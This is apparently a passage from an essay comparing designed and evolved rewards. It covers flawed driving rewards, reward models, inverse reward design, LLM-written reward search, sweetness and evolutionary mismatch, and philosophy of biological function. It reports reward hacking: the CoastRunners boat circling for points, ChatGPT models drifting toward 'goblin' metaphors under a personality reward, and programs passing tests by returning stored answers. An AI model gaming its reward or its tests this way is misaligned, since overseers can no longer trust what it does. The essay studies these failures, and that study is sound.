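Researchers can also design flawed rewards for published work, though they may do better than students with an hour to spare. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars. They had enough detail on nine to calculate the total reward in two cases: a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashes a higher total.

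Suppose a car earns 1 point for every metre of progress and loses 100 for a crash. On a 1-kilometre trip, crashing halfway earns 400 points (500 − 100), and staying parked earns 0. Raising the penalty to 10,000 correctly ranks staying parked above crashing halfway. But a car that crashes once every 10 kilometres then scores 0, the same as a parked car, because 10 kilometres of progress earns 10,000 points.

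Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even crash rate for all nine. None of the reward functions demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would have favoured driving over staying parked at 2,000 times that teenager's crash rate. (One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where road safety is not the point.)

Designers have a reasonable excuse for mild penalties, because an agent that is just learning to drive crashes constantly, and a realistic penalty might teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this, but point out that a penalty suited to a beginner becomes wrong as its driving improves. They suggest deciding on the true penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it gradually.

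The guarantee for bonuses had been available for about two decades, but these researchers made little use of it. At least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded styles of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Knox and colleagues examined eight of those 13 closely. None of the eight separated its bonuses from the true reward or discussed whether the bonuses were safe. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, could make a car less likely to move away from an erratic pedestrian.

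Eight sets of authors told Knox and colleagues that they had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues think this may be why they found no spectacular loopholes, since a designer who sees a car driving in circles will change the reward. The faults that survive are those that test drives don't expose. If a car rarely crashes in testing, nobody watching it can tell how small the penalty for a crash is. Natural selection likewise removes only the faults that affect the lives animals actually lead.

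Trial and error is not always a failure of foresight. Knox and colleagues defend it for tuning a separate bonus, and for cases where the designer learns something about what she wants from the agent's behaviour. For example, a passenger may not know how much she dislikes hard braking until she experiences it.

### Scoring what nobody can list

Rewards for language models are even harder to write in advance, because nobody can list all the good answers to an open-ended question. Developers instead write procedures to score whatever answer the model gives, and in 2025 and 2026 they commonly combined several such procedures.

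The simplest kind of reward comes from an automatic check. If a maths problem has a known answer, or a program has to pass a set of tests, a short script can grade the output. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of its R1 reasoning model, with rewards for a correct final answer and for the required format. Its researchers avoided using a neural network as the grader at that stage, partly because they had found that models could exploit one. But a script checks only the result, not how the model reached it, so a program can pass every test by recognising the test inputs and returning stored answers.

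Many requests, such as those for medical advice, have no single result to check. For these, developers can use a rubric, which is a list of criteria, each worth points. One criterion might be that the answer tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. A second language model decides which criteria the answer meets. People can inspect each criterion beforehand, but an answer gets no points for anything the rubric's writer forgot to include, and the grading model can make mistakes.

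A learned grader, or reward model, requires less foresight about content. People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network learns to assign scores that predict their choices. If $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, a standard formula for the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a predicted chance of about 73% of being preferred. Once trained, the network can score answers that no person has seen. Its developers chose the comparisons and the training method, but none of them wrote the rule that the network applies, and they can't easily read it from the network's weights.

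### Treating a written reward as evidence

Researchers train a reward model by treating people's comparisons as evidence of what they want. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed treating a written reward function the same way. A designer writes a reward with certain environments in mind, so it is evidence of what she wants in those environments but may be very weak evidence of what she wants in others.

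In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the kinds of ground a robot crosses. The designer has true weights $w^*$ in mind but writes down $\tilde{w}$, while thinking of a training environment $\tilde{M}$. The probability that she writes $\tilde{w}$ is

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi(\tilde{w}, \tilde{M})}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,\big]\Big)$$

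Here $\pi(\tilde{w}, \tilde{M})$ is the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, $\xi$ is a path that results from this behaviour, and $\phi(\xi)$ counts the path's features. The expression in square brackets is therefore the true value of a path that the robot takes when it follows the written reward. Designers are more likely to write rewards that lead to truly good behaviour in $\tilde{M}$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably they do so. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer the true weights from the weights it was given.

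In one example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She doesn't think about lava because there is none in the training environment, but the robot later encounters some. If it follows the reward as written, it drives straight across the lava because the reward includes no penalty for doing so.

Suppose instead that the robot starts with three equally likely guesses about the true value of a lava square: −10, 0 and +10. The training environment has no lava, so all three guesses make the written reward equally probable, and the robot learns nothing about lava from it. Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot safe, because the guesses average 0 and a robot that used the average would still take the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made their robot judge each route by the least favourable of the plausible rewards, so it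 goes around the lava. In their simulations, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. But such a robot may also avoid a harmless paved path it has never seen.

The experiment with the 30 participants offers some support for this idea. Booth and colleagues note that many of the reward functions worked in one arrangement of food and water but failed in another. But the participants knew that the positions would vary, and 17% of them failed even when food and water were in adjacent corners. The formula also assumes that a designer's errors scatter randomly around good designs, but these participants tended to make the same mistake. They scored individual moments without considering how the rewards would add up. Booth and colleagues suggest that future methods should allow for such systematic mistakes.

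### Letting a search write the reward

If designers use trial and error, they can have a program run the trials, but the program needs a way to tell which reward works best. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, point out that specifying this can be circular, since someone who could write a formula for good driving could probably have written a good reward already. So they had people watch the driving and judge it.

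GPT-4, a language model, was asked to write reward functions as short Python programs. It wrote 16 programs in each of seven generations, and a separate simulated car learned from each one. Ten evaluators then watched pairs of clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds and chose the better driver. An Elo system, like the one that ranks chess players, converted their choices into fitness scores. A new reward function survived if its score at least matched its subgroup's average. GPT-4 then read what the evaluators had liked and disliked, and produced the next generation by changing one component of a successful program or combining parts of two.

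A new group of evaluators compared the final results. The car trained on the best evolved reward had a rating of 1575, against 1397 for a car trained on an expert-designed reward and 1586 for a human driver. The 178-point gap between the two trained cars corresponds to the higher-rated one winning about 74% of comparisons. These results come from only two random seeds, and the near tie with the human did not hold in heavier traffic. When Hazra and colleagues used the same reward to train cars there, the cars lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000, compared with 71 under the expert's reward and all 1,000 for the human driver. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the cars sometimes failed to see oncoming traffic, in which case the reward may not be the cause.

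Each generation of driving took about 50 hours on 16 powerful processors. In *EvoNav*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed for a similar search for robots that move through crowds. Their program first scores candidate rewards, without training any robot, by how well their rankings of recorded journeys agree with a simple rule that puts success first, then progress, then avoiding collisions. The candidates that pass this stage are used to train small networks, and full training comes last. In simulations with varied pedestrians, the resulting robot reached its goal 93.22% of the time, compared with 89.35% for CrowdNav++, an earlier system with a hand-designed reward. It also had fewer collisions.

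However, Zhao and colleagues report that their robot intrudes on people's personal space more of the time than CrowdNav++ does, scoring 7.71 against 4.18. Two rival systems that also used language models to write rewards scored above 7. The rule in the first stage doesn't include personal space. A search is unlikely to protect something its criterion leaves out, so this omission may have caused the difference, but it is hard to be sure because later stages use more measures.

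*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes the most recent of these systems. The system gives a language model three roles: one proposes unusual rewards, one cautiously repairs the best reward so far, and one combines successful rewards. It keeps the five best rewards and tests 80 candidates in total for each task. It ranks them by a measure of task performance that, like fitness, the learner never receives.

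Chang and colleagues report that their evolved rewards scored an average of 2.49 over six tasks, on a scale where 0 is the result of rewarding only success and 1 is the result of an expert-written reward. Most of the lead over the expert comes from one task, opening a cabinet, where the expert's reward achieved only 0.123 and the evolved reward a perfect 1.0, which is 8.1 on this scale. Without that task, the average is about 1.4. The evolved reward still did at least slightly better than the expert's on every task.

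These programs are less blind than natural selection, because a language model reads a report on what went wrong and edits the reward accordingly. But even a very small search can still surprise the people who set it up. In *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021) searched for rewards in the video game Pong. They divided the screen into three regions and assigned each a reward of 0 or 1 for when the ball was there, so there were only eight possible rewards. For the goal of losing, the search settled on a reward of 0 everywhere, which taught the agent nothing, and an untrained agent loses. For the goal of long rallies, the search chose a reward that also rewarded the agent when the ball got past the opponent, which ends the rally. Muszyński and colleagues comment that a person would probably not have chosen some of these rewards.

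People can read a reward that consists of a few numbers or a Python program, which Hazra and colleagues consider an important advantage over learned graders. But designers usually read it only after the search has selected it. Their foresight went into the selection criterion and the set of rewards that the search could consider. *Reward Function Design: A Starter Pack*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that choosing that set may be the harder part. It accepts that trial and error may have to settle how strong each drive should be, as people also differ in their innate drives. But even a good search cannot help if every available option is bad, so theory first has to supply a set that contains some good ones.

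In simple cases, designers can limit a search to a safe set of rewards. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, mention work by Elfwing and colleagues, who used a genetic algorithm to set the weights of a potential-based bonus for agents that gathered food. The theorem of Ng and colleagues ensures that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever weights the algorithm finds.

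### Mice bred to run

Animal breeders have set criteria for much longer than programmers have. A breeder who keeps the calmest dogs or the keenest hunters probably changes what the animals find rewarding, but breeders rarely measure this. Terry Belke and Theodore Garland measured it in 2007, in mice from lines that Garland's group had bred for running. In each generation, the group had given young mice a running wheel for six days and bred from those that ran furthest on the last two. The selected lines came to run more than twice as far each day as unselected lines.

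Although these mice had been bred to run farther each day, they were less willing than ordinary mice to work for short runs. Belke and Garland taught both groups to press a lever that released a wheel. When each reward was 90 seconds of running, almost all the ordinary mice earned 20 turns, but few of the selected mice did. When each turn lasted 30 minutes, nearly all the mice in both groups earned 20, so the selected mice could learn the task and would work for a long run. Belke and Garland suggest that breeding for total daily distance had made short runs less rewarding.

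Garland's group deliberately selected for daily distance, but nobody chose to make short runs less rewarding, and the obvious prediction was the opposite. The breeders had no more foresight about the reward than natural selection does, but they did have a purpose to compare the result with. If they had wanted mice that were eager for a quick sprint, they could have concluded from the lever presses that the breeding had gone wrong, whereas the same lever presses from a wild mouse would not count as anyone's failure.

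## When a reward leads an agent astray, what has failed?

An agent can do something harmful or pointless even when nothing is wrong with its reward function. The kitchen robot can go wrong in four ways, each with a different cause.

The original camera rule never matched what the designer wanted, because covering the lens earned the point just as surely as cleaning the floor.

A rule can also match at first and then stop matching when the environment changes. Suppose the designer mounts the camera on the ceiling, out of the robot's reach, and the camera reliably detects crumbs on the white floor. The owners then lay dark tiles. The camera no longer detects the crumbs, so the robot gets its point for driving in and doing nothing.

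The robot that drove to the fridge had a correct reward but had learned another goal.

Finally, a robot may fully satisfy its author's standard and still leave someone worse off. If the designer wants only a clean floor, a robot that cleans it noisily at three in the morning meets her objective but wakes the family downstairs.

It helps to check how much reward the behaviour earns, and then how well it does by the author's standard:

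| What happened | Reward earned | Result by the author's standard |
|---|---|---|
| The reward never matched the standard | High | Poor from the start |
| The environment changed | High | Poor since the change |
| The agent learned another goal | Low | Poor |
| The standard favours something harmful | High | Good |

All four can happen whether the author is natural selection or a person.

### The taste for sweetness

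The human taste for sweetness is the usual example of a reward that worked until the environment changed. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* describes it as a rule to eat sweet food immediately. The rule suited a world where food was scarce and sweetness indicated calories. Where sugar is cheap and always available, someone who follows the rule can easily eat more than their body uses.

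Claiming that a changed environment causes a modern illness is easier than showing it. *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility* sets out three criteria for such claims. The first is that the condition must be more common or more severe in the new environment than in the ancestral one. Researchers can't examine the ancestral population, so they use present-day subsistence societies as a stand-in, although these are not ancestral either.

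Non-caloric sweeteners changed the environment differently from cheap sugar, which supplies too much of the energy that sweetness used to predict. They supply the taste with almost no energy. In humans, the sweetener sucralose activates the sweet receptors on the tongue and stimulates brain regions associated with food reward, according to *Impacts of non-nutritive sweeteners on the human microbiome*. So one might expect an animal to like a sweetener as much as sugar.

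*Sweet Taste Is Complex*, a review, describes an experiment in which mice could choose between sugar and an equally sweet non-caloric sweetener, and came to prefer the sugar within 48 hours. Sensors in the gut detect sugar and signal to the brain through the vagus nerve. When researchers silenced these nerve fibres, the mice still liked sweet things but never developed the preference for sugar. *Mechanisms and Functions of Sweet Reception in Oral and Extraoral Organs* reports that mice lacking part of the sweet receptor show no preference for artificial sweeteners but keep a weaker preference for sugar. Sugar therefore rewards a mouse through at least two channels, and a sweetener works on only one of them.

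Some researchers suspect that separating sweetness from calories disturbs appetite and makes people gain weight. People who use sweeteners do tend to gain more weight, but *Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Their Implications on the Development of Metabolic Syndrome* reports limited evidence that sweeteners are the cause. People who are already gaining weight may be more likely to choose diet drinks. Randomised trials have found the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts, according to *Dietary Guidance, Sensory, Health and Safety Considerations*. So a diet drink breaks the link between sweetness and energy, but that may be an advantage for someone who would otherwise drink sugar.

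Sweetness was an imperfect guide to energy in the wild too. The fruit of an African plant, *Pentadiplandra brazzeana*, contains brazzein, a protein that tastes intensely sweet to humans but provides little energy, as Guevara, Veilleux and colleagues (2016) explain in *Potential arms race in the coevolution of primates and angiosperms*. Powdered brazzein is 2,000 times sweeter than a 2% sugar solution, according to *Label-free analytical characterization of brazzein produced with the filamentous fungus Trichoderma reesei*. An animal that filled up on this fruit would get plenty of reward but little nourishment.

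Selection may have corrected this error in the western lowland gorilla. Most apes and Old World monkeys share a version of the sweet receptor that is associated with tasting brazzein, but this gorilla has a different one. According to *Systematic analysis reveals novel insight into the molecular determinants of function*, nobody yet knows whether gorillas can taste brazzein. It is also unclear how often human ancestors ate the fruit, so the flaw in their reward may have done them very little harm.

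People can also learn the wrong goal from a taste that works correctly. A child who has only ever smelled vanilla in cakes and ice cream might push a chair to the cupboard, climb up and gulp vanilla extract from the bottle. She pursued the smell competently, but it was only a secondary reinforcer, and the extract is bitter, so her taste for sweetness gave her no reward. Unlike a robot that has finished training, she is still learning, so she probably won't drink it again.

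The taste for sweetness can also harm someone without reducing his fitness. Suppose a man eats sweets all his life, raises as many healthy children as his neighbours and develops diabetes at 65. If his illness doesn't affect how his descendants fare, his fitness is unchanged. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, distinguishes fitness from welfare for this sort of reason. One of his examples is depression, which some researchers think evolved to make people withdraw from hopeless goals. Even if they are right, he argues, an environment that never triggered depression would be good, other things being equal.

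### The boat that kept circling

The best-known example of a designed reward going wrong is probably in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI was training agents on video games, including the boat race CoastRunners. Most people understand that the aim is to finish quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would reflect a well-run race.

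In a boat-racing game, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players. The score on this course had never matched the objective of finishing the race, and the agent exploited that mismatch.

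Small changes to the story would change what had failed. If the targets on the training course had lain only along the route and never reappeared, the score might have worked well enough until someone used it on a second course with a lagoon. The cause of the failure would then have been the change in environment.

Or suppose that OpenAI had rewarded the agent only for finishing, but that a line of targets led to the finish on every training course. The boat might then have learned to follow targets, and on a new course it might have followed them into the lagoon even though this earned no reward. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a similar experiment. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and when they moved it to an environment with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

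The designers might instead have wanted the highest possible score, as some players of arcade games do. Circling in the lagoon would then be a success by their standard, although it would still spoil the race for anyone whose boat was rammed. The agent would behave exactly as it did when OpenAI observed it, so nobody could tell which kind of failure had occurred by watching the boat without also knowing what its designers wanted.

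### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's language models exploited a training reward in a similar way in 2025 and 2026. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

The increase was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Part of the difference came from the personality's instructions to be playful. But OpenAI also compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for sounding nerdy tended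 to be higher when one of these words appeared.

The designers wanted a playful, nerdy style and unknowingly gave higher rewards to answers that mentioned goblins. This is the same kind of fault as in the boat race, but much harder to see. A boat that is on fire and going backwards is obviously not racing well, whereas one "little goblin" in an answer can be charming. OpenAI writes that no test score fell to reveal the problem, which became hard to miss only as the creatures appeared more often.

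The habit also spread to answers that this reward had never scored. During training, mentions of the creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop, in which developers reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures even more often than the previous model did. This looks like goal misgeneralisation, because the habit appeared in situations where it earned no reward. But the reward was also faulty in training, so the case combines misgeneralisation with a faulty reward.

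Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about language models from failures in simple agents, since a language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The goblins are a reason for some caution about this argument, because GPT-5.1 could presumably have explained that most answers don't need a goblin, but training had still made it more likely to mention one. However, Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that such failures will become catastrophic, and the goblins are not evidence for that claim.

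### When one reward can be hacked against another

The camera rule was hackable by a formal test that comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under one reward function, and $J_2(\pi)$ its total under another, with later rewards discounted as usual. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

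$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the total of one and lowers the total of the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and an agent that improves by the proxy cannot get worse by the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the two rooms. The proxy and the owner's reward are therefore a hackable pair. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. The kitchen can make up for at most one other room, so when the proxy ranks one outcome above another, the owner at worst values them equally.

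But this safety disappears if the robot can make random choices. Suppose it always cleans the attic and flips a coin to decide whether to clean the bedroom. It then averages 1.5 points by both the proxy and the owner's values. A robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen gets 1 point by the proxy and 2 by the owner's values. The coin-flipping robot scores higher by the proxy, but the owner would be better off with the other one.

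Skalse and colleagues proved that in any environment, if the set of policies includes all stochastic ones (those that may choose at random), a pair of reward functions can be unhackable in only two cases. Either both rank every policy in the same order, or at least one is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same total. Under these conditions, no proxy is both simpler than the true reward and perfectly safe to pursue.

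The proof relies on a policy's expected total reward being a weighted sum, in which the reward for each action in each state is multiplied by how often the agent takes that action there. Random choices allow those frequencies to be adjusted by tiny amounts. If two reward functions assign even slightly different relative values to two things, some small trade between those things will raise the total under one function and lower it under the other.

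It doesn't help to consider only policies that come close to the best possible score, because the theorem covers those as well. A finite list of policies leaves more room. For almost any such list, there is a proxy that differs from the true reward in a non-trivial way and is still unhackable. (The original theorem overlooked an exception, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects: the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on a single line.)

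The test is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a pair as hackable if a dishwashing robot could do more good by solving climate change, although no robot will discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, calls the test "clearly too restrictive" and instead requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under an ordinary reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes such a proxy as hackable, under this definition, if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

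The two definitions may classify the goblin case differently. The nerdiness reward easily fails the strict test, because it could score an answer with a needless goblin above a slightly better one without. Whether it fails the looser test depends on whether pursuing that reward as far as possible would make the model worse overall than it was before. OpenAI counted mentions of goblins but did not measure this.

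### Hackable in which environment?

Applying the strict test to an evolved reward requires specifying the animal's environment. A taste for sweetness, for example, is a more useful guide for an animal that lives on fruit than for one that lives on leaves. *Differentiated adaptive evolution, episodic relaxation of selective constraints, and pseudogenization* reports that selection on a sweet-taste gene relaxed in the ancestors of the leaf-eating colobine monkeys, possibly because of their diet.

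One also has to choose a measure of fitness in that environment. It might count surviving children or grandchildren, or include help given to relatives, and these measures can rank the same behaviour differently. A woman who gives her honey to her sister's children may lower her own count of surviving children and raise the number of copies of her genes. With a designer, one can at least ask which result she wanted. (Whether selection has a standard that anything can violate is a further question.)

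Once these choices are made, the definition applies, because it requires only two ways of ranking policies. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues also assumes a finite world in which both totals are sums of rewards for single actions, and an animal's fitness may not be such a sum.

An animal in an African forest where the brazzein plant grows could follow a policy of eating the intensely sweet fruit all day, or one of digging up dull but nourishing roots. Eating the fruit yields more sweetness, but digging up roots leads to more surviving offspring, so sweetness and fitness were a hackable pair even before anyone refined sugar. The claim that the taste for sweetness matched fitness until recently can therefore only mean that animals seldom came across cases where the two disagreed, or lost little when they did.

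### Misspecification and mismatch

A reward can be wrong in itself, or a sound reward can end up in an environment it doesn't suit. Natural selection and human designers can each produce both kinds of failure. Writers commonly use "misspecification" for the failures of designed rewards, which suggests the first kind, and "mismatch" for those of evolved rewards, which suggests the second.

Designed rewards often fail because the environment changes. In Booth and colleagues' experiment, at least a third of the participants wrote a reward that worked in one layout of food and water but failed in another. In its post on the boat race, OpenAI similarly warns that an agent might learn from many racing games that driving off the road carries a small penalty, and then apply the same small penalty where leaving the road is far more serious.

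Evolved rewards can also be imperfect in the environment where they evolved. Brazzein suggests this, but little is known about what human ancestors ate. The taste for poison that evolved in most runs of Kanagawa and Doya's simulation is clearer evidence, because they knew their agents' whole history. Biologists already accept such flaws in other traits. *Integrating Evolutionary, Cultural, and Computational Psychiatry* gives the example of human birth, which has remained painful and often dangerous under selection because changing the birth canal would have greater disadvantages.

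Biologists don't agree on what "mismatch" means, either. Elisabeth Lloyd and colleagues, whom Cofnas quotes, use it only for harmful consequences, usually to fitness but sometimes to welfare. Cofnas uses it for any change in the environment that stops a trait from having the effect it was selected for, whether or not the change does harm. Mice in a place without cats have no use for their ability to escape them, and he counts this as mismatch even though the mice are better off. Manus (2018), in *Evolutionary mismatch*, uses the word when a new environment no longer favours gene variants that used to be adaptive.

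Whether a taste for sweetness counts as a mismatch depends on the definition. A diet drink is a mismatch for Cofnas, because the taste no longer leads to energy, but not for Lloyd and colleagues if the drinker is healthier for it. The man with diabetes at 65 suffers a mismatch if welfare counts, but his illness doesn't stop selection from favouring a sweet tooth, so Manus's definition doesn't cover him. The narrower sense, which requires harm, is more useful for discussing failures, as long as one says whether the harm is to fitness or to welfare.

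The usual pairing still makes some sense. A reward that has spread through a population must have worked tolerably well for many generations, so its worst faults probably appear after the environment changes. A designer's first attempt has no such history and may be wrong from the first run. Evolved and designed rewards therefore differ in how often each failure occurs, but a designed reward that has worked for years can also fail when the environment changes.

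The boat race could go under both headings. The game's scoring worked reasonably well for human players, who mostly wanted to finish the race anyway and treated the targets as a bonus. OpenAI then gave the same score to an agent that had no other reason to finish. The game's designers had written a sound rule, but it was applied to a kind of player they hadn't planned for. As the agent's only reward, which is how OpenAI chose to use it, the score was wrong from the beginning.

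## Can selection get a reward wrong if it intended nothing?

People often say that a sweetener tricks the tongue, which implies that the tongue has a function and has failed to perform it. Natural selection has no intentions, and philosophers disagree about what else could give the tongue a function.

### A robot that guards a sleeper

In the 1980s the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century. She can live that long only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401, and the capsule will need power and protection for more than 400 years. She could install it in a well-chosen spot, but then it couldn't move if someone decided to build a road there. So she builds a giant robot to carry the capsule, look for energy and get out of danger.

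She will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other sleepers may build similar robots that compete for the same fuel and water, and hers will need to work out when cooperating is worthwhile. It will set itself smaller goals, some of which may turn out badly for her. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission for a different one.

Many people would say that the robot's purposes, such as finding fuel, derive entirely from those of the sleeper, who built it to keep her alive. Dennett points out that the story closely resembles Dawkins's picture of animals as survival machines for genes. He concludes that if the robot's purposes are derived, so are ours.

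Dennett himself raises the obvious objection that the sleeper plans her robot consciously, whereas no foresighted engineer planned any animal, and genes can't reason. He answers that selection can favour a design for one reason rather than another without representing the reason. Hearts spread because they pump blood, not because they make a rhythmic sound, and for Dennett this is enough to say what hearts are for. The ability to think about reasons came later, as a product of the same process.

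Dennett (1993) also plays down the contrast between selection and engineers in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*. He argues that some engineers are brilliant and others adopt whatever solution occurs to them, but neither sort is guaranteed to find the right design, so the differences are only of degree. This is fair about foresight, since most designers of rewards seem to rely on trial and error. But even a dull engineer has an objective that her design can miss, and the comparison doesn't show that selection has one.

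### Where a standard could come from

John Searle, one of Dennett's main opponents, holds that artefacts have purposes only because people give them purposes, and he says much the same about biological functions. The heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks, but calling this its function reflects the value people place on survival. If people valued thumping noises above all, they could say the heart's function was to thump and the loudest heart was the best. On this view, a taste for sugar is neither right nor wrong until someone decides what it ought to achieve, so a doctor might call it a fault while a soft-drink company might call it a success.

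Fred Dretske distinguished assigned functions, which depend on people's purposes, from natural functions, which don't. A doorbell has an assigned function, so if a short circuit makes it ring when nobody is at the door, this is an error only because people installed the bell to tell them about visitors. Dretske thought that an animal's inner states could be in error regardless of anyone's purposes, and he tried to explain this through learning. Repeated experience gives a state a job in the animal's life, which it can then do badly. He accepted that a machine might acquire natural functions in this way, though it could not have them when it was first built.

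Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske's account needs a sharp line between the time when a state is acquiring its function and the time when it can be wrong, and nothing marks that line. The account also gives no natural function to unlearned states, which is awkward for primary reinforcers such as sugar, which animals don't have to learn to like. Dennett replied that if trial and error in one lifetime can give a state a function, trial and error over many generations should be able to as well.

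A trait's selected-effect function is the effect that explains why selection kept it. Pumping blood is the heart's function because it helped earlier animals survive. A heart that can't pump blood therefore fails to meet a standard that nobody intended. The philosopher Ruth Millikan defends a view of this kind in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*.

Dennett and Millikan agree that selection matters to what a trait is for, but they disagree about how much it settles. Dennett thinks saying what a trait is for always involves interpretation, and that if the evidence supports two interpretations equally well, there is no further fact about which is right. Millikan thinks the history of selection usually settles the question, even if nobody can recover that history. She is right that missing evidence about the past doesn't make the past indefinite.

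Selected-effect functions differ from a designer's intentions in when they begin. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, imagined that the first *Stegosaurus* with fins on its back got them by mutation and was cooled by them. He was inclined to say that the fins were not an adaptation in that animal, only in later ones. By the same reasoning, when a mutation first made red berries taste sweet to one small foraging animal, the new taste had no function, so it would not have failed at anything if the berries had poisoned the animal. The designer's camera rule, by contrast, had a function from its first run because she intended it to do something.

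Functions are also narrower than fitness. We can rank any reward an animal might have by its effect on fitness, but a reward has a function only if some benefit it provided explains why it is there. In most runs of Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, the agents evolved a small reward for eating poison. Eating poison lowered their fitness, so the reward was bad by that standard. But if the reward spread by chance, or as a side effect of the reward for ordinary food, it has no function and so can't be failing to perform one.

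### Does saccharin fool the tongue?

Saccharin activates the sweet receptor but provides no energy. Whether this is an error depends on what the receptor is for. Allulose, a rare sugar, is a useful comparison because it tastes fairly sweet but provides only about a tenth of the energy of table sugar.

| If the receptor's function is to detect | Table sugar | Allulose | Saccharin |
|---|---|---|---|
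| Sweetness | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Sugar | Correct | Correct | Error |
| Usable energy | Correct | Mostly an error | Error |

If the receptor is for detecting sweetness, as in the top row, it would never make a mistake, because a substance tastes sweet by activating this receptor. Philosophers worry about this reasoning because it works for any detector. If one adds each apparent mistake to the list of things the receptor is supposed to detect (sugar, or saccharin, or brazzein), no mistakes remain.

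A frog flicks its tongue at small dark things that move, and it will swallow a lead pellet if someone tosses one past. Millikan argues that the frog's eye signals food, not just "small dark speck", so the pellet triggers a false signal. Flicking the tongue leads to more frogs because it catches food, and being small and dark plays no direct part in that. The same argument rules out the view that a sweet taste signals only sweetness. Tasting something sweet helped our ancestors only if something useful then reached the gut, so saccharin does count as an error.

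It is harder to choose between sugar and energy, because sugar helped by supplying energy. Millikan accepts this kind of vagueness and doubts that any principle could settle whether the frog's eye detects flies, nutrition or certain proteins. There may also be no definite answer about whether rewarding allulose is an error, but rewarding saccharin is an error on either reading.

This kind of error doesn't mean the receptor is broken, since saccharin activates it in the normal way. As Millikan points out, selection keeps a mechanism because it worked better than its competitors, not because it always worked. For example, people are very good at telling faces apart but still mix up identical twins.

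Some errors may even be part of a good tradeoff. Many animals respond strongly to shapes with left-right symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, before there were buildings, such a shape usually meant that another animal was facing them. A detector like this gives false alarms, but Dennett notes that it may still be better than a slower, more accurate one when the other animal is a predator. A sweet receptor that responds to a few useless molecules could be a good tradeoff too, as long as those molecules are rare. So one mistake by the receptor doesn't show that the reward function is poor, because that depends on how often such mistakes happen and how much harm they do.

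### Properties that always occur together

Fodor thought that selection could not support even these distinctions. Suppose that in some ancestral environment, the sweet foods were exactly the foods that contained energy. Animals that sought sweetness and animals that sought energy would have eaten the same things and left the same number of young. A breeder could still favour one kind, because she can have one property in mind. Selection has no mind, so Fodor concluded that there is no fact about which kind it favoured.

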